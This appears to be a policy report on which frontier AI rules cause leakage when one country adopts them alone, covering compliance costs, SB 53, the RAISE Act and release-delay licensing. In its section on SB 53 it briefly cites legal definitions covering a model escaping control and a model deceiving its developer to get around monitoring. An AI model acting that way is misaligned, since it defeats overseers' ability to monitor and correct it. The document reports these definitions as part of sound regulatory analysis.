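# Which frontier AI rules cause leakage when one country adopts them alone: disclosure duties and capability limits compared

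## What is leakage, and how do the kinds of rule differ?

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws often identify them by compute, the amount of computation used to train or run a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes in a survey of AI governance.

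Leakage is risky activity that arises abroad, or outside a rule's coverage, because one country adopted the rule. The activity it restrains at home may continue abroad, or foreign developers may take it over. Governments mostly write frontier AI rules separately, so they have to consider this risk for both disclosure duties, which require little more of a developer than information, and capability limits, which would restrict how capable a model may become.

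### The leakage rate

The term "leakage" comes from climate policy. In the early 1990s, economists began to model what would happen if only rich countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions. Felder and Rutherford (1993), in *Unilateral CO2 Reductions and Carbon Leakage*, simulated six world regions from 1990 to 2100. When only the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made cuts, the other regions had an incentive to free-ride, and global emissions fell by less than the OECD's own reduction. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, measures leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them.

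The same ratio can be used for AI, for example if a rule lowers risky activity by 100 units at home but raises it by 30 units abroad.

leakage rate = increase abroad ÷ decrease at home = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

net fall = 100 − 30 = 70 units

A rule can cause a lot of leakage and still achieve a net reduction. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, considers an emissions cut of 100 tonnes that causes a rise of 95 tonnes elsewhere. Total emissions fall by 5 tonnes, but few politicians would want such a policy. If the rise is only 20 or 30 tonnes, the environmental gain is significant, but the policy can still fail if people debate only the amount leaked.

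The leakage rate can also exceed 100% or fall below zero. Görlach and Zelljadt (2018), in *Forms and Channels of Carbon Leakage*, a study for the German Environment Agency, explain that it would exceed 100% if all the lost production went to dirtier plants, though they report that researchers think this unlikely. If a smelter moves to a country with plentiful hydropower, the rate is 0% even though the smelter has gone. AI leakage likewise depends on how much risk moves. A training run may become more dangerous if it moves to a data centre with poor protection against theft, but may be no more dangerous in a country with equivalent rules. For rates below zero, Copeland and Taylor (2004), in *Free trade and global warming*, showed in a trade model that emissions cuts by rich countries can lead poor ones to cut theirs out of self-interest. A limit on AI at home could have a similar effect if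 it left foreign developers with less to copy.

Leakage is hard to measure because the rate compares the world with the rule to a world without it, which nobody can observe. Görlach and Zelljadt give the example of aluminium production in the EU, which began to decline in the late 1990s, long before the EU put a price on carbon, for reasons that included expensive energy and the removal of tariffs. Similarly, if a developer builds a data centre abroad because electricity is cheap there, that is not leakage, even if its lobbyists blame regulation.

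Leakage is harder to measure for AI than for carbon because risky AI activity has no agreed unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Training compute is the obvious substitute, but it is a poor measure for any rule that makes the same amount of compute safer.

### How activity escapes a rule

The most familiar channel is relocation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines the companies that rent out computing power, says that AI developers and compute providers may move their businesses to places with lower standards, or move only their workloads. Moving a workload is much easier, because it can run on rented chips in another country without researchers and their families having to move. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that taxes on data centres give mobile firms a reason to change where they train and run models.

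In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a market in permits for AI computation. They warn that firms might relocate to avoid buying the permits, and call this "AI leakage". Carbon markets in Europe, China, California and South Korea have addressed the same risk by giving away many permits, which lowers the cost of staying.

Activity can leak even if no company moves. If a rule delays domestic models or raises their price, customers and investors can turn to foreign developers. Climate economists distinguish a quick form of leakage, in which foreign plants with spare capacity win market share, from a slow form, in which new plants are built abroad. For AI, the quick form would be customers switching to a foreign model already on sale, and the slow form would be investment in foreign data centres.

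Activity can also escape a rule without leaving the country. Görlach and Zelljadt note that if only large firms pay for carbon, emissions can shift to smaller firms in the same country. AI laws are prone to this because so many of them depend on thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as the standard means of deciding who must comply with what, and gives the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that set its threshold at a training cost of $100 million. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, size thresholds are brittle and encourage firms to restructure to avoid them. A developer might train just under the threshold or split one project among several companies.

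Climate research suggests one more channel for leakage, which the AI literature has barely discussed. When some countries burn less oil, the price of oil falls and others burn more. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, find in simulations of EU policy that this fuel-market effect outweighs the loss of business to foreign competitors, unless fuel supply responds strongly to price and fuel demand responds weakly. Something similar could happen with AI chips. If a large country capped training compute and its developers bought fewer chips, foreign developers might get more of them, or get them sooner. Export controls could prevent this, and the capped developers might use their chips to serve customers instead. This kind of leakage would occur only under a rule that cuts demand for chips, which a duty to publish a safety framework does not do.

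### Leakage and relative position

A rule can weaken a country's relative position, meaning how far its best developers are ahead of or behind those of its rivals, without causing any leakage. Suppose the best developers in country A are twelve months ahead of those in country B, and both advance at the same pace. Country A then adopts a rule that slows its developers by a quarter for one year. They make nine months' worth of progress in that year while B's developers make twelve, so A's lead shrinks to nine months. The leakage rate is still zero, because B's developers have trained nothing that they would not have trained anyway.

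Leakage can also be 100% while the lead stays intact, if A's developers respond to the rule by moving their training runs to a third country and continuing at full speed there.

Political arguments tend to conflate leakage with a loss of relative position. Resources for the Future observes that in climate policy, this allows people to defend the protection of domestic industry on environmental grounds. The conflation also appears in the AI debate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the industry's case against safety rules, reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and that even modest compliance requirements could undermine national security by slowing progress. The first claim is about leakage and the second is about relative position, so each needs its own evidence. Data centres moving abroad would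 support the first claim but not the second, which needs evidence that the rule slows American companies.

Concern about relative position is easier to justify for a lead over a military rival than for the commercial gains from AI. A lead is relative by definition, so one side can gain a month only if the other loses it. Trade, however, can make both sides richer, and Görlach and Zelljadt relay Paul Krugman's argument that countries therefore do not compete as companies do. Some economists would give relative position little attention for this reason, which is a fair objection to much talk of national competitiveness, including talk about AI's commercial gains.

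### Why the ratio misleads for disclosure duties

The leakage rate is unreliable for disclosure duties, which oblige developers to publish or report information. These duties barely reduce activity at home, so the denominator is close to zero and the rate can take almost any value. Climate economists seldom have this problem, because climate policies aim to reduce emissions.

If a disclosure duty leads one small developer to move 2 units of activity abroad and nothing else changes, activity falls by 2 at home and rises by 2 abroad, so the leakage rate is 100%. The capability limit in the earlier example had a rate of only 30%, but it sent 30 units abroad, fifteen times as much. Ranking the two rules by their rates would make the disclosure duty look leakier. If no developer left and nobody trained any less, the rate would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

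The leakage rate also misses the benefits of a disclosure duty. Such a duty informs regulators and the public, and it may make developers more careful because others are watching, but neither benefit shows up as a fall in activity. Even for carbon, the IPCC warns that the rate does not cover the full range of effects. For disclosure duties, the amount of activity that moves is a better guide than the rate.

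### The kinds of rule

The table lists the main kinds of rule, from mildest to most severe, by what each lets a government hold back.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the government can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Publish or report information, such as a safety framework or a transparency report | Nothing, though it can punish silence or false statements |
| Incident reporting | Notify an authority when something goes seriously wrong | Nothing |
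| Testing duty | Have a model evaluated for dangerous capabilities | Nothing, whatever the result |
| Licensing | Obtain approval before training or releasing a model | Any model that fails to win approval |
| Compute cap | Keep a training run, or capability research, under a ceiling on compute | All work above the ceiling |
| Waiting period | Refrain for a set time after training from using a new model to improve later ones | The new model's contribution to research |
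| Pause | Stop developing more capable models | All further growth in capability |

Incident reporting is a form of disclosure, but it has its own row because an event triggers it. The last three rows are capability limits. A compute cap and a waiting period are about equally severe, and which restrains developers more depends on how low the cap is and how long the wait is.

The order down to licensing follows *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and several AI companies. They begin with disclosure and reporting, then move to a supervisory authority that can fine developers, and end with licences, which they would keep for activities that could cause large-scale harm that other approaches cannot contain. They also distinguish licences to deploy from licences to develop. A licence to deploy is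 like the approval of a medicine, which a company may develop but not sell until it has passed its tests. Licences to develop are rarer, and the precedents they cite are the American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

Capability limits have had less attention in this literature. Anderljung and colleagues list avoiding large jumps in capability among possible safety standards. A regulator could express this as a compute cap that rises over time, set at a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe and adjusted for more efficient algorithms. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) mentions that detailed rules could ban specific capabilities or limit training compute.

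How strict a rule looks on paper is only a rough guide to how strict it is in practice. A compute cap set far above any training run that a company plans will restrain nobody, and a testing duty with no deadline for the testers can delay a release for as long as a licence requirement would.

### Where a rule applies

Two equally strict rules can cause very different amounts of leakage if one applies where a model is developed and the other where it is offered to users. A development rule covers training and research done in a country or by its companies. A supply rule covers any model that people in the country can use, wherever it was developed.

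Anderljung and colleagues discuss this distinction under the heading "regulatory flight". They worry that regulation could backfire if AI companies moved to places with lighter rules, and they suggest that regulating which models people in a jurisdiction can use is a promising remedy. People are unlikely to move abroad to use an AI model, and companies want to sell to them where they live. The white paper cites the "California Effect" and the "Brussels Effect", in which firms voluntarily follow Californian or EU rules well beyond those borders. The reasoning is sound, but the paper lists the issue among its uncertainties and offers no measurements. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that a tax on consumption leaks less than a tax on computation, because consumption is harder to relocate.

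Under a supply rule, flight means that a company stops selling in the country concerned but keeps its laboratory where it was. Whether it would do so depends mainly on how many customers it would lose. For this reason, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that the United Kingdom's limited market leaves it open to regulatory flight. It also warns that overly strict British rules could deny people the benefits of the technology without much reducing the risk to the world. A supply rule in a small market may therefore cause almost no leakage but also do almost nothing to reduce that risk.

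A second weakness of pure supply rules is that they miss harm a model does before anyone offers it to the public. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves may steal a model before release, and that developers use models internally or may never intend to release them. Actual laws can cover more than a pure supply rule would. *Beyond Training* cites research which finds that the EU's AI Act covers systems in internal use with only narrow exceptions, although how those duties would work in practice remains undeveloped.

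Disclosure, testing and deployment licence rules are easy to apply to the supply of models, while compute caps, waiting periods and pauses apply to their development. A government could try to turn a compute cap into a supply rule by barring every model, domestic or foreign, whose training exceeded the cap, but it would then have to find out how much compute was used in training runs abroad. If many governments did this in different ways, companies would face a patchwork of rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments and companies to have to trade off the risk of arbitrage between national rules against the risk of fragmentation among them.

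### Three measures for comparing the rules

Compliance cost is the money and staff time a developer spends obeying a rule. It gives the developer a reason to leave, though access to customers, skilled workers and infrastructure also affects where companies settle. Enforceability is a government's ability to detect a breach and respond, and it largely determines how much activity can escape the rule. The third measure, relative position, is best counted in the months of lead lost because of a rule.

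The amount of compliance work a rule creates can be a poor guide to how much it delays development. A pause requires very little paperwork but could use up a country's whole lead, while a reporting duty may occupy a compliance team all year without delaying any model.

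## What do disclosure and incident-reporting duties cost?

It is hard to tell how much disclosure laws add to leading developers' costs, because these developers already produce much of what the laws require. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so American disclosure duties come from the states. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties across its member states.

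### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot get under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot get under it by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

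| Duty under SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Other frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes, with a review every year | No |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes, including summaries of risk assessments | Yes, but only seven basic facts, such as release date and intended uses |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes, normally every three months | No |
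| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Give staff an anonymous channel for warnings | Yes | No, though it may not retaliate against staff who report dangers |

In the framework, the developer must explain its approach to ten matters, including how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, uses outside assessors and protects model weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy). California largely lets the developer decide what that approach is. The state defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control.

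The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

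New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended law defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It still differs from California's law in some respects, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office with power to write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state will also charge large developers to fund its oversight, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. Academic research is exempt.

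Illinois's SB 315 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and has similar duties to publish and report, but it goes furthest by also requiring annual independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in the country, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The audits begin in 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

The EU covers more models because its threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The evaluation duty makes complying with these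 rules more expensive than disclosure alone.

The scope of the EU's incident duty is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason. A vague duty can cost little because developers report little under it, but it can be expensive for a cautious company that pays lawyers to examine every malfunction.

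### What the estimates say

The closest thing to an official American estimate is for a rule proposed under President Biden that never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, would have surveyed companies with very large models or computing clusters every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that BIS expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to cover between zero and 15 companies.

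5,000 hours ÷ 15 companies ≈ 333 hours per company

The figure of 333 hours per company is the lowest consistent with the BIS numbers, since it assumes the largest number of companies. With five companies, each would need 1,000 hours. California's economists put a lawyer's wage at $100.61 an hour when they estimated the cost of a separate set of privacy rules. At that wage, 333 hours cost about $33,500 and 1,000 hours about $100,600.

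The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of Pundi X, a payments company that does not build frontier models, suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, which is an outsider's guess. At a lawyer's wage, the upper figure would pay for about 8,100 hours, or four people working full time. It is less than 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer in California.

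Estimates of this kind have a poor record. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of them. Rinehart reports that 76 included no dollar cost, one understated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgement and seldom checked the results later.

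Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year work under the BIS rule. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He suspects that official figures are too low. The chatbots' estimates for California's privacy rules fit that suspicion because they were much higher than the official ones. The evidence for the BIS rule is weaker, since one estimate was below the official figure and another was close to it. The chatbots had no access to any developer's accounts, and Rinehart offers their answers only as a gut check.

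In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of testing as well as paperwork. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous capabilities, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

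Alexander then asked people at AI laboratories whether this estimate seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for independent audits and a way to verify where chips are, which safety advocates might ask for next.

This 1% is the most useful figure available for the largest developers, because it comes partly from people who do the work, but it is very rough. On a $25 billion training run it amounts to $250 million, of which the tests account for $25 million and the rest has no breakdown. The percentage also depends on an unusually large training budget. The sponsors of SB 53, in a letter reproduced by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), described the covered companies as spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to train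 their most advanced models. For a $1 billion run, the same $25 million of testing would add 2.5%.

Much of that spending would happen without a law. A developer that already tests its models and publishes the results pays only for what the law adds:

added cost = spending with the law − spending without it

The California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently. SB 53 also accepts a system card, which many developers release with a new model, as a transparency report if it contains the required information. The sponsors, who were campaigning for the bill, therefore called the requirements "minimal" compared with existing practice. Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill. Still, a company that already publishes this material mainly has to pay for legal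 review, the summaries for the state and a procedure for incidents, while a company that has published little has more to do.

Regulators have costs too. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first financial year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff to review reports, investigate and enforce, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Taxpayers bear this cost, so it gives developers no reason to leave. New York instead charges large developers for the regulator's budget, which makes it a compliance cost.

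The EU's official cost estimates don't cover the duties for general-purpose models, because the European Commission assessed its original 2021 proposal before legislators added those duties. The cost of Illinois's audits is also hard to estimate. Alexander's second 1% would be $250 million on a $25 billion training run, but it also covers chip verification. The budgets he gives for METR and Apollo suggest that an audit alone would cost far less.

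### Why the burden falls with size

Most of these costs are fixed for each developer. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a company that spends $200 million on training as for one that spends $25 billion. Both need someone to watch for incidents and have to test for the same dangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Some costs do grow with a company. One that releases more models writes more transparency reports, and one with more users may have more incidents to examine. A month's delay also costs more in lost sales for a company with larger sales.

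Ignoring these variable costs, the share is easy to calculate:

compliance share = fixed cost ÷ training budget

Suppose a large developer has a training budget of $25 billion, and a small one has a budget of $200 million and revenue below $500 million. Suppose also that the full set of duties costs $26 million a year, with Alexander's $25 million for testing and $1 million for paperwork (slightly above the highest estimate for the BIS survey). The small developer's lighter duties would cost about $170,000, based on the highest chatbot estimate of 1,140 hours and Rinehart's rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants.

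| Developer | Duties | Annual cost | Share of training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Full | $26 million | 0.1% |
| Small | Full, if there were no revenue threshold | $26 million | 13% |
| Small | Light, as under SB 53 | $0.17 million | 0.08% |

Without a revenue threshold, the small developer would spend 125 times as large a share of its budget on compliance as the large developer. The threshold would bring its share slightly below the large developer's. The dollar figures are guesses, and the $26 million includes tests that many developers would run anyway, but the pattern holds for any large fixed cost.

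Costs also jump at the threshold. A developer whose revenue rises just above $500 million takes on the full duties the next year, which on these figures would cost it about 5% of revenue. A growing company would notice that expense, but it is too small to justify turning customers away to stay under the threshold.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers counts as small, however powerful its model. SB 53 allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to advise each year, from 2027, whether the definition of a large developer still captures the well-resourced ones. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) points out that deciding which companies to cover is among the first choices in putting the law into effect.

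The compute threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless legislators raise the threshold, developers well behind the frontier will also have to pay the fixed costs, which matter more to them.

Costs are very different for laws that cover many ordinary businesses. California's economists estimated that a risk assessment under the state's privacy rules would take each business 120 hours and cost $6,768. For all 52,326 businesses the law covers, that comes to about $354 million in the first year. Alexander makes a similar contrast with Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. He thinks such a law could do more damage than a safety law, because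 it discourages small organisations from using AI at all. Leakage from frontier rules depends more on the cost per developer than on the total, because each developer decides where to work.

Moving would save a developer very little of this cost. According to Mondaq, the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based. New York's final text is somewhat narrower and covers models developed or operated in the state. A large developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would still have to give up its Californian customers to escape California's law, and losing them would cost it far more than $26 million.

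### Delay and staff time

SB 53 itself does not make developers wait to release a model, although the laboratory staff whom Alexander consulted listed delay among the main burdens. A developer needs no approval and may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. It has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, and it reports incidents after they happen. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the approach "very light-touch".

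Work inside the company can still delay a release. The specialists who test a model often have to write or check its risk assessment too, so a second release may have to wait until they are free. A substantially modified version of an existing model needs its own report, which could burden a developer that updates its models often. SB 53 reduces this burden by letting large developers define in their frameworks which changes count as substantial.

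These costs could rise as California fills in the details. Ziosi notes that the state still has to work out how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort the incident information it receives. The law firm ZwillGen warns that developers may have to rewrite existing safety policies and model cards to make them specific enough, and combine them in a single framework. Most of that work would be a one-off expense.

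### Conflicting rules

Critics of state laws worry about the combined burden of many different rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues from experience with other digital technologies that a regulatory patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. He wants a single federal law that overrides state laws. The risk of a patchwork looked greater in 2025. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* pointed out that New York's bill, before its amendment, also defined covered models by training cost, with thresholds as low as $5 million, while a Michigan bill ignored compute altogether.

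Since then the enacted laws have moved closer together. New York adopted much of California's wording, and the New York State Senate's bill text repeats California's statement of purpose almost word for word. The insurance publisher IRMI lists four items that a New York incident report must contain, and California requires the same four. Dunne (2026), of George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, says the three state laws appear to be intentionally coordinated.

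Some differences remain, and Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, expects them to affect compliance. But differences do not always force a developer to break one law in order to obey another. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours, for example, also meets the 15-day limit. It has less time to investigate before reporting, though California lets it amend the report later. In practice, the strictest law determines the cost of compliance, and each additional law with similar terms adds little.

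OpenAI's behaviour supports this view. It endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it, published one governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress write those laws into federal law and then bar the states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A company that found the duties ruinous would be unlikely to ask for them nationwide. OpenAI's support is weaker evidence about other developers, since a large company can gain from fixed costs that weigh more on smaller rivals, and from a ban on stricter state laws.

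California and New York also have ways to avoid duplicate incident reporting. California's emergency office may accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict as the state's, and New York's new office has a similar power, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. California's clause covers only federal standards, so a report to the EU would not count. A country that acts alone could spare developers some of this cost by accepting equivalent reports made abroad.

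### Legal exposure from published promises

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes their voluntary promises legally binding. ZwillGen warns that misleading statements in these documents may now bring civil liability. A developer that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep its commitments vague.

The law limits this exposure. A false statement does not breach the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. A developer can also drop a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

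That freedom keeps the cost down but also reduces what the public gets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, objects that a company could drop a safety commitment just by publishing an updated policy. It adds that SB 53 lets a company declare that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Alexander's $25 million for testing is therefore partly a voluntary expense in California. Illinois's audits will make promises harder to ignore and will raise both fees and legal risk.

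John Bailey, who compares the three state laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), nevertheless thinks mandated transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument favours rules that are easy to revise as well as cheap to comply with. It is less persuasive for well-understood dangers, because a fixed minimum standard for them would not need frequent revision.

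### Secrets revealed to rivals

A disclosure duty could also reduce a country's lead if foreign developers learned something useful from the published documents. SB 53 lets a developer remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York also permits limited redactions.

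Developers do not have to publish the most sensitive material. They send incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use to the state in confidence, and California exempts these from public records requests. A rival can still learn from published test results what a model can do, and therefore what is worth attempting, but most large developers already reveal this when they advertise a new model.

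Confidential files are safe only if governments protect them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would spread useful warnings, but each additional agency with access would be another target for foreign intelligence services. California requires its emergency office to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them.

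Disclosure duties may also help protect secrets. Alexander argues that SB 53 contains the strictest AI cybersecurity rule in force, because large developers must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The law requires developers only to publish their protections and follow them, not to make them strong. But stolen weights would give a rival the model itself, which would help it far more than anything in a transparency report. If the duty prevented even one such theft, it could preserve more of a country's lead than the paperwork takes away.

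## When does testing before release become a licence?

A testing duty becomes a licence when a developer cannot release a model until someone else approves it. Disclosure laws such as California's let a company publish its report and its model on the same day. Some testing rules are no more restrictive than that, while others can keep a model off the market.

The lightest testing duty requires a developer to run certain evaluations, or to let a government institute run them, but the developer can still release the model on schedule even if it does badly. The duty is heavier if the developer has to wait for the result, because testing can then delay the launch. If the government can also refuse release because of the result, the rule is a licence, even if the law calls it something else.

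If the testers have no deadline, making developers wait for the results gives officials something close to a power to refuse release, because they can block a model by never finishing the tests. Voluntary testing can also work like a licence if developers expect the government to punish them for skipping it.

### What each step costs

Testing would cost a large developer roughly $25 million a year, as estimated in the previous section, while a duty to wait before release would also mean lost sales. Recent figures for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, indicate the scale of those sales. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* for the Financial Times, reports that the company's revenue in July was equivalent to $65 billion a year. Its most expensive model, Fable 5, accounted for about 11% of customers' spending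 on its tools, according to the payments company Ramp.

$65 billion × 11% ÷ 365 ≈ $20 million a day

A similar calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives about $25 million a day, using the 23% share of spending in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and Hammond's figure of just over $40 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue. Both results probably overstate the loss, because they measure revenue rather than profit and because customers who can't buy the newest model may buy an older one from the same company. Even so, a day or two of delay could cost about as much as a year of testing.

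If regulators can refuse a release, the developer also risks never being able to sell the model. Suppose a model would earn $20 million a day for 180 days before a successor replaced it, or $3.6 billion in total, that waiting shortens that period, and that regulators refuse one model in twenty.

expected cost = testing + (95% × sales lost by waiting) + (5% × all sales)

| Rule | Expected cost for one model |
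|---|---|
| Test only | $25 million |
| Test and wait 30 days | $625 million |
| Test and wait 90 days | $1.8 billion |
| Test, wait 30 days and face a 5% chance of refusal | $775 million |

On these assumptions, the length of the wait matters more than the chance of refusal. But the table leaves out how uncertainty affects planning. A business customer may hesitate to build a product on a model that the government could forbid, and investors may want a higher return from a company whose main product needs permission. The table also assumes that the wait begins when the model is otherwise ready for sale. If government testers work alongside the developer's own testers, the added delay could be close to zero.

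### Delay of release and delay of development

Delaying a release mostly costs a developer revenue. Its researchers can still use the finished model in their own work and begin training the next one, so requiring a licence to deploy does little to reduce a country's lead in capability. Delaying development slows progress directly, because the next model arrives later.

Still, a long enough release delay can slow development. A developer that loses $1.8 billion in sales has less to spend on chips, and it learns less about how its model fails in ordinary use. The lost income matters more to a company that funds its research from sales than to one with a rich parent company.

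A licence to train delays development by design. An export licence can delay both development and release, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A laboratory with foreign researchers may therefore need permission to let them use its model.

### Where current rules and proposals fall

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026. The draft reportedly included a voluntary window of up to 90 days for the government to examine a model before release. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's briefing *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's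 *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The US president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That limited release may come well before the public one.

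Sources disagree on how much the order changed between May and June. BGR and SiliconANGLE describe the signed version as scaled back, but an editor's note to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Officials may have already cut the text before that draft was published.

Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. At most, the section creates a voluntary wait with a time limit. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026) thought the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal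 oversight. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a mandatory licence on one company, using its export powers rather than the framework.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further than the order. It would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could not deploy such a model unless they took part and handed over whatever officials requested, possibly including the weights, but they would not have to pass the tests. The delay before release would depend on how much officials asked for. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, so a developer that would lose $20 million a day in sales by waiting might prefer to pay it unless courts set a much higher amount.

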